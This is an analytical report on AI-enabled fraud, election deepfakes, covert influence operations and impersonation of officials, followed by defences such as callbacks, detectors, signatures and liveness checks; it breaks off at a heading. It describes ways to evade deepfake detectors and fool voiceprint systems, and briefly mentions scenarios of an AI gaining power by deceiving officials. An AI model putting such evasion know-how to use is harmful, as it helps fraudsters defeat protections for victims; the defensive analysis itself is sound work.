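The largest fraud organisations may save less money by using AI than newcomers do. Prosecutors allege in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Chairman of Prince Group Indicted for Operating Cambodian Forced-Labor Scam Compounds* that a Cambodian conglomerate ran compounds where people held against their will carried out cryptocurrency fraud. The US government was seeking to keep about $15 billion in bitcoin, more than 100 times the amount in the New York case. A gang that forces people to work already has cheap callers,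 but it could still use AI to write in more languages or to replace captives who might escape and talk to the police.

Some evidence suggests that AI also helps people without an organisation behind them. Forbes Italia describes a Chinese-speaking hacker who used AI agents to attack up to 100 organisations and stole data from hundreds of thousands of payment cards in five days. The attacks cost $8,000. The article also cites a September 2026 report in which Anthropic says AI is narrowing the resource gap between state operations and a single criminal.

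The hacker broke into computers, so the case is only indirect evidence about deception. Stolen card data also still has to be turned into money. But the case supports the idea that one person can now attempt what used to require a team. If voice cloning and laundering are both for sale, a newcomer might be able to assemble a fraud against a company in the same way, though each supplier would take part of the profit.

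In the large corporate frauds, the money seems to have gone mainly to groups with several members that could move money across borders. That may be partly because these are the frauds people hear about. Prosecutors and journalists look into a €95 million theft, while a person who loses €800 to someone posing as their grandson may tell nobody.

Suppose there are 100 large frauds of $5 million each and 100,000 small ones of $1,000 each. The large ones cost $500 million and the small ones $100 million, a ratio of five to one. If victims report half of the large frauds but only one in 20 of the small ones, the recorded losses will be $250 million and $5 million, a ratio of 50 to one. Because newcomers are more likely to commit the small frauds, organised groups would appear far more dominant than they are.

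Companies also hide large losses. The fraud against Fideuram happened in February, but the public learned of it only in late September. The bank's half-year accounts, published before then, listed €38 million in charges unrelated to ordinary business, up from zero a year earlier. The bank mentioned growing fraud risks in the accounts but didn't link the charges to any particular case.

After the story came out, newspapers reported two more Milan investigations into frauds that used cloned voices. Il Giornale's *Con Whatsapp e l'IA truffate tre banche* reports that a manager at one bank authorised about €24 million in payments in May and that a smaller bank lost about €2 million. Both banks had gone to the prosecutors, so the police knew about these cases, but an earlier count based on news reports would have missed them.

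## Elections, officials and influence campaigns: what has been observed

People have used AI to fake candidates' voices in attempts to swing elections and to pose as cabinet ministers, and foreign operators have built networks of invented experts and journalists. There is still no confirmed case in which AI changed who won an election. Someone who fakes a candidate's voice has to fool thousands of voters, and the candidate can answer in public within hours. Posing as a cabinet minister is more like cloning a chief executive's voice to defraud one employee, because the targets are few and the conversation is private.

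### Fakes that tell people not to vote

On 21 January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, voters received a phone call from a voice that sounded like Joe Biden's. The voice told them to save their vote for November, although voting in a primary doesn't stop anyone from voting in the general election. State officials estimated that 5,000 to 25,000 people received the call. The caller ID showed the number of a Biden supporter who had once chaired the state's Democratic Party.

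Steve Kramer, a political consultant who had worked for Biden's rival Dean Phillips, later admitted he was behind the calls. He had paid a magician $150 to make the recording. He said he wanted to draw attention to the dangers of AI. Phillips's campaign said it had known nothing about the calls.

The call contained hardly any argument. It relied on Biden's authority with his own supporters, and it only had to get them to stay home, which is easier than getting them to vote for somebody else. Nobody knows how many stayed home because of it. Biden still won as a write-in candidate, with about 64% of the vote.

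The same call could matter in a closer race. If 3% of 25,000 recipients stayed home, the candidate would lose 750 votes. In 2000, George W. Bush won Florida, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes.

In October 2025, a few days before Ireland's presidential election, a fake news bulletin circulated online in which the candidate Catherine Connolly appeared to withdraw. She immediately denied withdrawing and won with about 63% of first-preference votes. Like Biden, she was so far ahead that we can infer little from her victory about how many people believed the fake.

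### AI advertisements in the 2026 midterms

In the US midterm elections of November 2026, most of the money spent on AI fakes came from candidates and the groups that supported them. The Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, counted advertisements that someone had generated or enhanced with AI. It published figures in May and September, and CNA's *Why AI ads and foreign meddling did not seem to sway* reports the last count before the vote:

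| Date of count | AI ads found | Spending on them |
|---|---|---|
| May | 33 | About $20 million |
| 4 September | 164 | Just under $80 million |
| Last weekend before the election | Nearly 300 | Over $187 million |

The comparable figure for 2024 was about $50,000, according to Erika Fowler, the project's co-director. Some of the growth may come from the project looking harder for AI, since it relies on news reports, disclaimers and its own staff to spot it. But the project also misses ads in which the AI is hard to see, so the true totals are probably higher.

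Wesleyan Media Project's *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026) reports that, as of September, 83% of the spending came from Republican candidates and groups supporting them, and 14% from the Democratic side. Ads that did not disclose AI use accounted for 78% of the money. KPBS's *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (2026) reports that the Republican share had risen above 90% by the election.

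Campaigns used AI almost only to attack opponents, according to the Washington Examiner's *AI deepfake ads invade midterm election campaigns* (2026). James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the Senate in Texas, was a frequent target. Citizens for Sanity, a Republican group, paid for a deepfake of him singing in a dress. Another of its ads, which PolitiFact examined, showed a lifelike Talarico saying that Jesus was a radical feminist. The campaign of his opponent, Ken Paxton, showed Talarico defacing a Bible with a crayon. In Michigan, the Republican Mike Rogers depicted his opponent, Abdul El-Sayed, inside a Trojan horse with other left-wing politicians who were plotting to take over the state.

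Few viewers probably thought the horse was real. An ad like this might still leave them with a false belief about El-Sayed's politics, but that has always been the aim of ordinary attack ads. The remark about Jesus attributed to Talarico is a clearer case of deception, because a viewer could easily think he had said it.

Talarico and El-Sayed both won. Two other candidates whose campaigns had used AI fakes lost: Bruce Blakeman, who ran for governor of New York, and Spencer Pratt, who ran for mayor of Los Angeles. Basil Smikle, a Democratic strategist, thinks that the ads often failed because they were absurd and that voters respond better to true stories told by real people. One Texas voter told KPBS that an AI ad makes him think the candidate doesn't care.

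These defeats are weak evidence that the ads had no effect. Democrats won by a landslide nationally, and an ad that cut a six-point defeat to five points would have worked without changing the winner. Campaigns also tend to spend the most where they fear losing. During the Republican primary, Paxton's side ran an AI ad in which his rival, Senator John Cornyn, danced with a Democratic congresswoman. Paxton won that primary and lost the general election, but neither result shows what the AI ads contributed. To measure their effect, a campaign would have to show an ad in some randomly chosen districts and not in others, then compare the votes.

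AI's low price probably made little difference to the biggest advertisers. Most of the $187 million they spent went on showing the ads, and the total comes to more than $600,000 per ad. If AI saved $50,000 on filming an ad, the total cost of that ad would fall by less than a tenth. Small organisations gain more, because without the saving they may not be able to make an ad at all. The Express Tribune (2026) gives the example of a county Republican committee in Virginia, which released three AI ads attacking the state's governor.

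Democrats also used AI, including in the Texas primaries, and they can buy the same tools, so the lopsided spending may reflect one party's choices in one year rather than a lasting advantage. Brendan Steinhauser, a Republican strategist, expects that by 2028 viewers will be unable to recognise AI ads. He also expects campaigns to target the ads at individuals based on their online behaviour. The experiments on persuasion found only small gains from personalised messages, so the realism may matter more than the targeting.

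### A fabricated accuser in Texas

On 20 October, the day after early voting began in Texas, a new account on X posted two videos that falsely accused Talarico of sexual assault. In one, a man posing as a former student told his story to the camera. Researchers at Clemson University and two companies, Graphika and Alethea, attributed the videos to a Russian operation they call Storm-1516.

KPBS's *Russia steps up election influence efforts in final stretch of midterms* (2026) describes how the story spread. A network of 15 accounts, apparently bots, shared it immediately. About 12 hours later, three accounts with large followings reposted one of the videos. Other accounts then shared those posts in replies to politicians and journalists, who might have given the story a much bigger audience. Darren Linvill of Clemson says that Storm-1516 typically films real actors and uses AI to swap their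 faces, and that Russian operations increasingly pay influencers to spread their claims.

One video had about 857,000 views within 24 hours, and a single post eventually passed 1.3 million, according to IBTimes UK's *Russia-Linked AI Fakes Steal Real Americans' Identities To Target Democratic Senate Candidates* (2026). X suspended the first account and one of the large ones within two days, but copies were still circulating a week later.

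The post's 1.3 million views aren't a count of voters, and many of the viewers probably lived outside Texas. If one in ten views came from a different Texan voter, 130,000 voters saw the post, or less than 1% of the state's roughly 18 million registered voters. Some of those 130,000 would have disbelieved it or already decided how to vote.

Google's and Microsoft's AI tools also repeated the claim, writes Jessica Brandt, a former US intelligence official, in the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*. She thinks this can make a false claim more credible than any social media post can. Someone who asks a chatbot about a video they doubt is trying to be careful, and would take the chatbot's answer as independent confirmation.

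*What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026) cites a Pew survey in which only 8% of US adults said they had used a chatbot for information about the 2026 election. It also describes tests in which chatbots gave correct answers about when, where and how to vote 92% to 95% of the time, though less often in Spanish, and did well at rejecting conspiracy theories. Chatbots may be worse at rejecting new lies than old ones, because for the first few days the web contains the lie and very few corrections.

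A second fake used the name and photograph of a woman who had interned for Sherrod Brown, the Democratic candidate for the Senate in Ohio. Using a real person's name makes an accusation easier to believe, but it also lets reporters check the claim with that person. The former intern told the Associated Press that the claims were completely false. Hany Farid, who studies deepfakes at Dartmouth College, called the video a "fairly low-tech fake".

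Two senior Democrats on the congressional intelligence committees also blamed Russia for a campaign to discredit candidates, according to Meduza's *For weeks, deepfake celebrities have been telling Americans not to vote* (2026). They had a political interest in blaming Russia because the targets were fellow Democrats. But the New York Times had already reported in September that US intelligence agencies had found new Russian operations using AI, according to NV's *US intelligence detects new campaign ahead of November midterms* (2026). The Russian government has denied interfering in US elections.

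### Posing as senior officials

In May 2025, the FBI warned that impostors had been posing as senior US officials in text messages and AI-generated voice messages since April. Many of the people they contacted were current or former officials. After some friendly messages, the impostor would suggest moving to another messaging service and send a link. Following the link could give the impostor access to the person's account.

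Each stolen account supplies a new list of contacts who trust its owner. If each account has 200 contacts and 1% of them fall for the trick, every theft leads to two more, and the fifth round of thefts adds 32 accounts. In practice the growth would soon slow, because officials have many of the same contacts and warn each other.

The same month, newspapers reported that someone had impersonated Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, in messages and calls to senators, governors and business executives. Some recipients heard a voice that sounded like hers. The impostor asked one member of Congress for a list of people whom the president could pardon. In June, an impostor using the name of Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, contacted three foreign ministers, a governor and a member of Congress on Signal, an encrypted messaging app, and left voice messages for at least two of them.

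An impostor can also use a live video call. In September 2024, Ben Cardin, who chaired the Senate's foreign relations committee, spoke to someone who looked and sounded like Dmytro Kuleba, until recently Ukraine's foreign minister. The caller asked about the coming US election and whether Cardin supported firing long-range missiles into Russia. The questions seemed out of character, so Cardin ended the call and reported it.

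In December 2025, the FBI said impostors were still posing as senior officials. Two months later, OpenAI announced that it had banned accounts whose owners had used ChatGPT while posing as US officials, law firms and a dating agency, according to Insurance Journal's *From Dating Scams to Fake Lawyers* (2026). One small group, probably in China, had asked ChatGPT about US citizens and the locations of federal buildings, and for advice on face-swapping software.

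These impostors wanted money, information or access. None is publicly known to have changed a government's decision, though a pardon list or a senator's private view on missiles would be valuable to a foreign state. People report the calls they recognize as fake, so most known cases are failures. Chong Ja Ian, a political scientist in Singapore, told CNA that people who have been targeted have a reason to keep quiet. That reason would be especially strong for a minister who had told a fake Rubio something confidential.

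This kind of impersonation comes closest to the scenarios in which an AI gains power by deceiving a few people in high office. It also doesn't need a large audience, which most election fakes need and fail to reach. But a foreign minister can call the real secretary of state to check, and a governor who receives a strange order can ask lawyers and staff about it.

### Invented experts and journalists

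The companies that supply AI models can see how influence operations use them. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reports that by October 2025 the company had disrupted more than 40 networks that broke its rules, including scams and other abuses as well as influence operations. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) includes four case studies of covert influence operations. Insurance Journal reports that OpenAI banned accounts, some linked to Chinese law enforcement and some involved in a smear campaign against Japan's prime minister.

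In August 2026, OpenAI described a network operating from Russia that promoted the International Burke Institute, supposedly a community of experts in Israel. The institute published an index of countries' "sovereignty" that favoured Russia. It claimed that Francis Fukuyama and Noam Chomsky were among its experts. Investigators checked 36 of its articles and found that 34 were copies of work published elsewhere. One article on migration carried the name of an Australian professor of food science.

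AI had a small part in this. The operators used ChatGPT mostly to write posts advertising the articles, and told it to hide any sign that they were Russian. Most of the posts had few views, though some related Telegram channels had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) rates the operation at the lower end of category three on the Breakout Scale, a six-point scale of how far an influence operation spreads. Category three means the operation used several platforms and reached some real people on them.

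A larger Russian operation had more success in Latin America. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* (October 2026) calls it "Dark Clark". According to CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation*, the operators set up a false research organisation and hired local people, who apparently did not know whom they were working for. The operators had them interview real experts and write real reports, partly to damage Ukraine's reputation. OpenAI rated the operation category five, its highest rating so far, because it had probably led politicians in several countries to comment in public.

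A politician's comment is better evidence of influence than a view count, but it doesn't show that anyone changed a vote or a policy. The operators also exaggerated their work and may have misled whoever was paying for it. They claimed to have spread fake "leaked" recordings in Bolivia, which OpenAI couldn't confirm, and they asked ChatGPT to find incidents they had no part in but could take credit for.

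The October report also covers a network from Iran that invented seven journalists. Its operators used ChatGPT to polish articles about the US-Iran war and to write emails pitching them to editors. About a dozen outlets published nearly 100 of the articles. None of the outlets seems to have been a major news organisation, according to Hindustan Times' *Iranian operatives used AI to plant fake stories in US media*. OpenAI couldn't tie the network to the Iranian government and thought it looked like a commercial firm that sold influence to a client.

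Both operations used an audience that someone else had built. A new account on X has no readers, while an established magazine has readers who trust its editors to have checked who the author is. It is easier to reach people this way than by producing more posts. Graphika found that three groups of China-linked accounts on X drew most of their attention from one another. A Russian operation known as Doppelgänger produced more than 150,000 posts aimed at the US, Israel and France and used over 1,000 bots to promote them, but that volume doesn't guarantee a real audience.

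OpenAI's reports can't show how common such influence operations are. The company sees only what people do with its own models, and operators can switch to a competitor's model or run one on their own computers. OpenAI later acknowledged that the actor behind an operation it stopped in 2024 had reappeared the next year in one that Anthropic exposed. Careless operators are also easier to catch, so the reports may make influence operations look clumsier than they are.

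### AI swarms

Many researchers worry less about these networks than about what might replace them. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025; published in *Science* in 2026) defines a malicious swarm as a set of AI agents that keep lasting identities and memories, pursue shared goals while varying what they write, adapt to people's reactions in real time, need little human oversight and can work across several platforms.

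Parts of such a swarm already exist. The network behind the fake institute posted on five platforms, and one in OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) posed as Chinese immigrants to encourage an influencer who criticised the US. Its operators asked ChatGPT for code to log in to many accounts automatically. But people still planned these operations, wrote the prompts and read the results. None of them shows agents coordinating and changing tactics by themselves, which would make a swarm new.

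The predicted harm comes mainly from false consensus. Suppose 1,000 real members of a forum are evenly divided on a question, and 200 AI personas join one side. That side now appears to have 58% support (700 of 1,200). People who go along with what others seem to think may then join it, making the majority partly real. The 200 opinions would all come from one source, like the AI's repeated accusations against the politician's adviser.

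Russia's Internet Research Agency ran fake accounts on Twitter during the 2016 US election. Schroeder and colleagues cite research showing that 1% of users saw 70% of this material, and that it had no detectable effect on opinions or turnout. They think the cost and slowness of human operators held the agency back, and that AI could overcome both. AI would write more posts for less money, but whether it could reach a wider audience depends on what platforms recommend and whom people follow.

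Swarms could also strengthen people who never use them. If feeds fill with machine-written posts, users and platforms may fall back on signs of trust such as verified accounts, large followings and existing fame. Politicians, celebrities and big brands would then get more attention, and ordinary people less. Schroeder and colleagues add that the result might be better if people turned to accountable journalism instead. They present all these harms as conditional, and so far nobody has documented a full swarm in an election.

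### The liar's dividend

A politician can benefit from deepfakes without making one, by dismissing a genuine recording as fake. In September 2025, reporters asked Donald Trump about a video of someone throwing a bag out of a White House window. He said it was probably AI, although the White House had already told a reporter that it showed a contractor doing maintenance. He added that if something really bad happened, he might have to blame AI.

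*The Liar's Dividend*, by Kaylyn Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno, tested whether politicians benefit from denying true stories. In five survey experiments, more than 15,000 American adults learned about real scandals involving politicians. Some then read an invented response in which the politician called the story fake. One version stressed that nobody can know what is true any more, and another told supporters that the politician's enemies were behind the story.

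When people had only read about the scandal, both versions of the denial raised support for the politician, including among people from the other party, and worked better than an apology or silence. When people had watched a video of the politician's behaviour, the denials had little effect. The denials didn't reduce people's general trust in the media.

These results suggest that the liar's dividend is real but depends on the medium, and that deepfakes aren't necessary for it, since politicians gained most by denying written reports. The result for video may not last, because the study appeared in early 2024, before convincing AI videos were common, and its participants had good reason to believe what they saw.

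A calculation with invented numbers shows how that could change. Suppose a politician always denies a fake video and denies a genuine one half the time. If 1% of such videos are fake, a viewer who hears a denial should be 98% sure that the video is genuine. If other people's fakes raise that share to 30%, the viewer should be only 54% sure. The denial then helps the politician more, even though the politician is no more truthful than before.

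Doubt about whether recordings are genuine also helps innocent people. Talarico was telling the truth when he called the videos of his accusers fake, and voters who knew about deepfakes had more reason to believe him. The doubt helps guilty people when nobody can show which recordings are genuine, and even then, those with loyal supporters and a large platform gain the most.

Warnings about deepfakes may add to the problem. NATO StratCom COE, a research centre that advises NATO countries on information warfare, argued in an early paper that hype about deepfakes makes it easier to claim that genuine information is fake. In a UC San Diego survey, 61% of Americans were concerned that deepfakes had affected the midterms, including 66% of Republicans and 58% of Democrats. These figures don't show how many people saw or believed a deepfake. But people who expect fakes are more likely to believe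 someone who falsely denies that genuine information is real.

### Can fakes matter without changing results?

Researchers who looked for effects on the 2024 elections also found little. The Alan Turing Institute in London counted 16 viral AI fakes or falsehoods in the UK's general election and 11 in the European Parliament and French elections combined, and found no sign that they had changed a result. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan of Princeton University examined 78 uses of AI in elections around the world. In half of them nobody was trying to deceive, and Kapoor and Narayanan thought most of the deceptive content could have been made cheaply without AI.

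Counts of viral fakes leave out what people share in private messaging groups, because outsiders can't see it. Saifuddin Ahmed of Nanyang Technological University in Singapore also points out that a falsehood about how to vote, spread just before polling day, leaves very little time for a correction. Both concerns are reasonable, and researchers could partly address them by asking voters to donate the political messages they receive. Until somebody does, the lack of data on private fakes is not evidence that they have an effect.

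Ahmed thinks the bigger danger is a gradual loss of trust in institutions, which election results can't measure. Bode and Groome report that election officials also fear AI content will undermine public trust, which they regard as their most valuable asset. AI's effect is hard to separate from other causes, because Americans' trust in government and the news had been falling for decades before deepfakes existed. Ahmed also told CNA that it is "still too early" to say whether the safeguards that AI companies and platforms put in place for the midterms worked.

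Romania's 2024 presidential election comes closest to a case of online manipulation changing who holds office. In December 2024, the constitutional court annulled the first round, which Călin Georgescu, a little-known nationalist, had unexpectedly won. Intelligence documents described a coordinated TikTok campaign for him. The court and the election authorities used their legal powers to bar him from the new election, which Nicușor Dan won in May 2025. Nobody has shown that AI was decisive in the TikTok campaign, or how many votes the campaign moved.

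### Who used the tools, and who gained

Incumbents had no clear advantage in the midterms. Most of the money spent on AI ads supported the party that held the presidency, but Blakeman and Pratt were running against incumbents, as was Paxton in his primary against Cornyn. The midterms were more competitive than Kunievsky's model, in which only the governing elite can move opinion. Wealthy campaigns could still show their ads to far more people than a county committee could, regardless of the software used to make the ads.

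Foreign states, above all Russia, were behind many of the covert operations, which seem to have gained attention more often than influence. One of their advantages is that they can keep trying after a failure. Storm-1516 attacked Tim Walz in 2024 and Talarico in 2026, and it can try again in the next election, whereas a losing candidate usually has to wait years for another chance.

Private firms earn the most dependable income from election and influence campaigns. Broadcasters and online platforms received most of the $187 million, whether or not the ads worked. Consultants and influencers get paid even when their side loses, and a contractor can earn money from a foreign government by claiming credit for events it had nothing to do with. AI companies decide which operators to ban and which operations to make public. Voters have depended more on what those companies choose to report since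 the US government cut back its election protection teams in 2025.

So far, AI has changed how candidates and states compete more clearly than it has changed who holds office. The midterms were a poor test of whether AI could change who wins, because the result followed the polls and wasn't close. A race decided by a few hundred votes would be a much harder test, and the losing side might blame AI whether or not it had changed the result.

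## Verification, detection and other security measures

A candidate can deny a fake video before most people vote, but an accountant on the phone with a fake chief executive may have only minutes to decide whether to make a payment. She can try to judge whether the voice is real, or she can check another way whether the chief executive wants the payment. The second approach doesn't get harder as voice clones improve.

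### Checking the order instead of the voice

The simplest check is to hang up and ring the chief executive on a number the company already has on file. The call goes to whoever holds that number, so even a perfect imitation doesn't help the fraudster. Fraudsters can make a false number appear on the victim's screen, but this doesn't let them answer calls to it.

The check fails if the accountant takes the number from the fraudster's own message, or if the fraudster has taken over the executive's phone account. An expert in TechTarget's *How executives can counter AI impersonation* recommends using trusted contact details that the company set up in advance, even in a real emergency.

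A two-person rule requires a second person to approve a payment before it is sent. If a fraudster would fool each approver 10% of the time and the second checks the request independently, both will be fooled only 1% of the time. If the second approver trusts the first, the rate stays near 10%. The New York investment bank stopped its $2.85 million transfer because its back-office staff hadn't spoken to the impostors.

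A payment delay gives people time to notice a fraud. If there is a 5% chance each hour that somebody notices, a 24-hour delay catches about 71% of frauds (1 − 0.95²⁴). But it holds up legitimate urgent payments too. A company could delay only first payments to new accounts. This would spare most routine payments and still cover most frauds, because an impostor usually needs the money sent to a new account.

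Colleagues can also agree on a code word or ask each other something only they would know. Ferrari caught an attempt to impersonate one of its executives this way, according to ITPro. A fraudster who has read years of the executive's messages may know the answer to a question about a shared memory, and a code word is no longer safe once somebody has emailed it.

The evidence for these rules consists of cases and expert advice, not trials comparing companies with and without them. The argument for them is still strong because the rules depend on who controls a phone number or an approval, not on how well people recognise voices.

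### When the confirmation is also false

The New York group's fake lawyers let employees feel they had checked the request. Dark Reading's *Deepfake Audio Nabs $35M in Corporate Heist* describes an earlier case in which a branch manager in the United Arab Emirates received a call in a cloned voice, as well as emails from a supposed director and a US lawyer said to be coordinating an acquisition. All the confirmation came from the same people as the request, so it was no better evidence than the first message.

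A second opinion therefore helps only if the company chooses who gives it. A lawyer the caller recommends doesn't provide one, even if a lawyer of that name exists. The accountant would have to find the law firm's number herself and ask for him.

Secrecy can prevent this kind of check, so the group's alleged script included lines to stop employees from talking to colleagues. A company could respond by naming two or three people with whom staff may discuss any payment, however confidential the deal, and a caller who objected would reveal the fraud. Alexander Leslie of Recorded Future told ITPro that similar warning signs include requests to exclude colleagues, use a new phone number or change who receives the money.

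Even a well-chosen check can fail if it doesn't reach the source of a request. At Fideuram, calling the chairman back would only have confirmed the order, because he had given it. For very large payments, the second approver should trace the request back to the person who first made it.

### Who may refuse an order

These rules take some power away from the chief executive, who can no longer move money just by telling an accountant to do it. The accountant gains a veto, although she still can't send the money on her own.

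An employee who can verify a payment request by phone may be reluctant to do so. Suppose she is 99% sure that a request for $5 million is genuine. The remaining 1% represents an expected loss of $50,000 to the company, which easily justifies a five-minute call. But if she expects the chief executive to be furious at the delay, she has a 99% chance of getting into trouble for checking. She might reasonably pay without checking, even though checking would be better for the company.

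Ira Winkler, a security executive, tells TechTarget that leaders should promise not to penalise employees who delay work to verify an unusual request. The promise would be more believable if chief executives thanked the first employee who refused them. It must also cover urgent orders from senior executives, since fraudsters imitate those.

A veto has drawbacks too. An employee could use it to obstruct a manager she dislikes, and a company that checks every small purchase will waste a lot of time. Most companies can limit this by requiring the check only for payments above a certain amount or when the recipient's details change.

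### Automated detectors

A detector is a model trained on genuine and fake recordings. It gives each new recording a score, and its operator chooses a cut-off above which recordings count as fake. Researchers often report the equal error rate, which is the error rate at the cut-off where the share of fakes the detector misses equals the share of genuine recordings it wrongly flags. Random guessing gives an equal error rate of 50%.

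Detectors do very well on the kinds of fakes they were trained on but can do much worse on others. *Vulnerabilities of Audio-Based Biometric Authentication Systems Against Deepfake Speech Synthesis* (Hong, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports on a detector whose equal error rate was 0.83% on speech from three familiar voice generators and 24.84% on speech from eight unfamiliar ones. Background noise raised the error rate on familiar fakes to 16.24%, but training with added noise reduced it to 2.55%.

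Suppose a bank receives a million calls and 100 of them use cloned voices. At the lower error rate, the detector would catch 99 of the fakes and also flag about 8,300 real customers. At the higher rate, it would catch 75 and flag about 248,000. Either way, nearly everyone it flagged would be a real customer, so a flag could justify calling the customer back but not closing the account.

Detectors have done worse on fakes found in circulation than on laboratory ones. *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra, Lee and colleagues, 2025) collected material that people had flagged as possibly fake on social media or a checking website in 2024. It measured how often a detector gave a random fake a higher score than a random genuine item. Three freely available audio detectors had done this at least 99% of the time on their original test data, but did so 43% to 58% of the time on the new material, where chance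 would give 50%.

The best commercial detectors in that study correctly classified 89% of audio, 82% of images and 78% of videos. The researchers estimated that trained analysts would get at least 90% right. The audio figure may be too high, because the team partly relied on commercial detectors to decide which recordings were fake. The products also dated from December 2024.

*VendorBench-100* (Deshmukh, Rashidunnabi and colleagues, 2026) tested newer products on 100 difficult images, 79 of them fake. Neural Defend got 96% right, although it flagged three of the 21 genuine images as fake. Three of the other four commercial products caught only 25% to 35% of the fakes and never flagged a genuine image. Two of these three were good at ranking fakes above genuine images, so a customer who lowered the default cut-off would have caught many more fakes.

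With so few images, the exact ranking doesn't mean much. Neural Defend's own *Neural Defend Ranks #1 in Global Audio Deepfake Detection Benchmark* (2026) also reports first place among 28 systems on an outside leaderboard. This is better evidence than a company's test of its own product, but the report still comes from a company with something to sell. Biometric Update's *New UK deepfake detection testing framework, challenge aim to meet crisis head-on* reports that in February 2026 the UK government announced a common framework for testing detectors. The framework could make such claims easier to compare.

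### Whether detectors can catch up

Detectors sometimes learn to recognise incidental features of their training data instead of signs of fakery. If all the fakes in a training set were compressed in the same way, a model can score well by recognising the compression. *What Do Deepfake Benchmarks Measure?* (2026) cites an analysis that attributes much of the field's apparent progress to such shortcuts.

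*Why Speech Deepfake Detectors Won't Generalize* (2025) gives two lasting reasons why detectors fail. Nobody can collect examples of every combination of generator, language and phone line. Synthetic speech also overlaps more with real speech as it improves. More data helps with the first problem but not the second.

More training data has so far made detectors much better. *A Data-Centric Approach to Generalizable Speech Deepfake Detection* (2025) reports that a more varied training set raised detection of speech from MiniMax, a commercial service, from 76% to 92%. For faces, Yermakov, Cech and colleagues (2025), in *Deepfake Detection that Generalizes Across Benchmarks*, made small changes to an existing image model and got good results across 14 datasets from 2019 to 2025. They also found that newer academic datasets weren't always harder. This is good evidence that detectors needn't fall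 further behind, but fraudsters, unlike academic datasets, can change their methods in response.

A fraudster can buy a detector and keep adjusting a fake until it passes, and sometimes a small change is enough. In Chandra and colleagues' tests, adding background music to fakes raised audio detectors' miss rate by 26 percentage points, even after the researchers had retrained the detectors on similar material. Some video detectors look for the faint colour changes that a pulse causes in the face, but TechTarget reports that researchers have made deepfakes that imitate these changes.

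### Signatures and watermarks

Content provenance helps honest people show where a file came from. Under a standard called C2PA, a camera or editing program can attach a signed record to a file. The software calculates a short code from the file's contents and signs it with a secret key. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, and if someone has changed the file since, its new code won't match the signed one.

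A valid signature proves that someone with the signing key signed a file and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the scene it shows was real. Someone could use a camera that signs its pictures to photograph a deepfake on a screen, or steal a key and sign anything.

A missing signature is only weak evidence that a file is fake while most genuine files don't have one. Suppose 1% of videos are fake and none of the fakes carries a trusted signature. If 5% of genuine videos are signed, an unsigned video has a 1.05% chance of being fake, barely above the original 1%. If 95% are signed, the chance rises to about 17%. Signatures would then be much more useful, but a witness whose old phone can't sign videos would have more trouble being believed than a news organisation with new cameras.

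Watermarks label AI-generated content. Google's SynthID, for example, hides a signal in an image as the generator makes it. If a checker finds the signal, the file probably came from a generator that uses SynthID. If it doesn't, the file could be genuine, come from another generator or have lost its watermark through editing. Deshmukh and colleagues point out that these schemes are voluntary, so they don't help with unmarked files or with developers who refuse to take part.

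Biometric Update's *Deepfakes detection increasingly vital to law enforcement, fraud defense alike* reports that Reality Defender, a company that sells detectors, argues that provenance methods such as metadata analysis are obsolete. That seems too strong, because if a politician digitally signs all her official videos, reporters can quickly check whether a new one came from her office. But these methods don't help an accountant on an ordinary phone call, who has no file to check.

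### Voice and face checks at banks

Some banks recognise customers by comparing a caller's voiceprint, a numerical description of the voice, with one on record. This screens out a stranger speaking normally, but a voice clone imitates the qualities that the software measures.

Hong and colleagues set a voiceprint system to accept the wrong person only once in 10,000 attempts. They then used about 20 minutes of speech from each of 50 Mandarin speakers to clone their voices with three freely available programs. The system accepted 43% to 83% of the clones, depending on the program. They tested a research model, not a bank's live system, which might also check the phone number or ask for a password. But the result is a good reason not to authorise payments by voice alone.

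A face check has to establish that a live person is in front of the camera, not a photo, a mask or a recording. Active liveness checks require the customer to do something, such as turn their head, while passive ones only analyse the image. Both can miss an injection attack, in which the fraudster's software feeds a deepfake straight into the app as if it came from the camera, so the app has to check for that separately.

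The US Department of Homeland Security has tested products for each step of opening an account remotely:

- **Identity documents.** None of the seven systems tested was robust, according to Biometric Update's *DHS RIVR results suggest most ID document validation disastrously ineffective*.
- **Matching a selfie to the document.** Ten of 16 systems met all the minimum standards, and five met the stricter goals (Biometric Update's *RIVR results show targeted selfie biometric spoof attacks divide the field*).
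- **Liveness.** Results varied widely among the 18 systems. The best let no attacks through, as Biometric Update's *Identy biometric PAD, Incode and Microblink document validation among RIVR winners* reports. Paravision (2026) says its own product was the only passive one to meet every standard.

Weak document checks matter even if the other two steps are excellent, because a fraudster can put his own photo on a forged document. He will then match the photo and pass the liveness check, since he is physically present. Kimery (2026), in *DHS expands RIVR testing to deepfakes, AI-generated IDs*, reports that the department is now expanding its tests to target deepfakes and AI-generated documents explicitly.

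### Training people

Training can make people a little better at spotting fake faces. In *Training humans for synthetic face image detection*, researchers randomly assigned 184 people to a short training session or a control group. Afterwards, the trained group's accuracy was 2.79 percentage points higher. They got better at recognising fake faces but worse at recognising real ones, so the training partly made them more suspicious of all faces.

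Listeners seem to be growing more suspicious even without training. *Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (2026) compared 1,768 listeners with those in a similar study from 2021. Accuracy on fake speech had hardly changed, going from 73% to 71%, but accuracy on genuine speech had fallen from 73% to 64%.

Teaching people to stop and think may work better than teaching them what to look for. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (2026) summarises a 2017 experiment by Jensen and colleagues in which people given mindfulness training were less likely to fall for phishing emails than people given either further training in rules or no training. Mindfulness training does not depend on spotting spelling mistakes or other flaws that AI has since removed.

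A fraudster who can email a whole department needs only one employee to make a mistake. If each of 50 employees has a 10% chance of clicking, the chance that at least one clicks is 99.5%. Training that halved each employee's risk would reduce this only to 92%, though it would halve the chances of a fraudster who had to fool one particular accountant. Companies could probably get more from the same training hours by practising the callback, which works even if the employee believes the voice.

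### Personhood credentials

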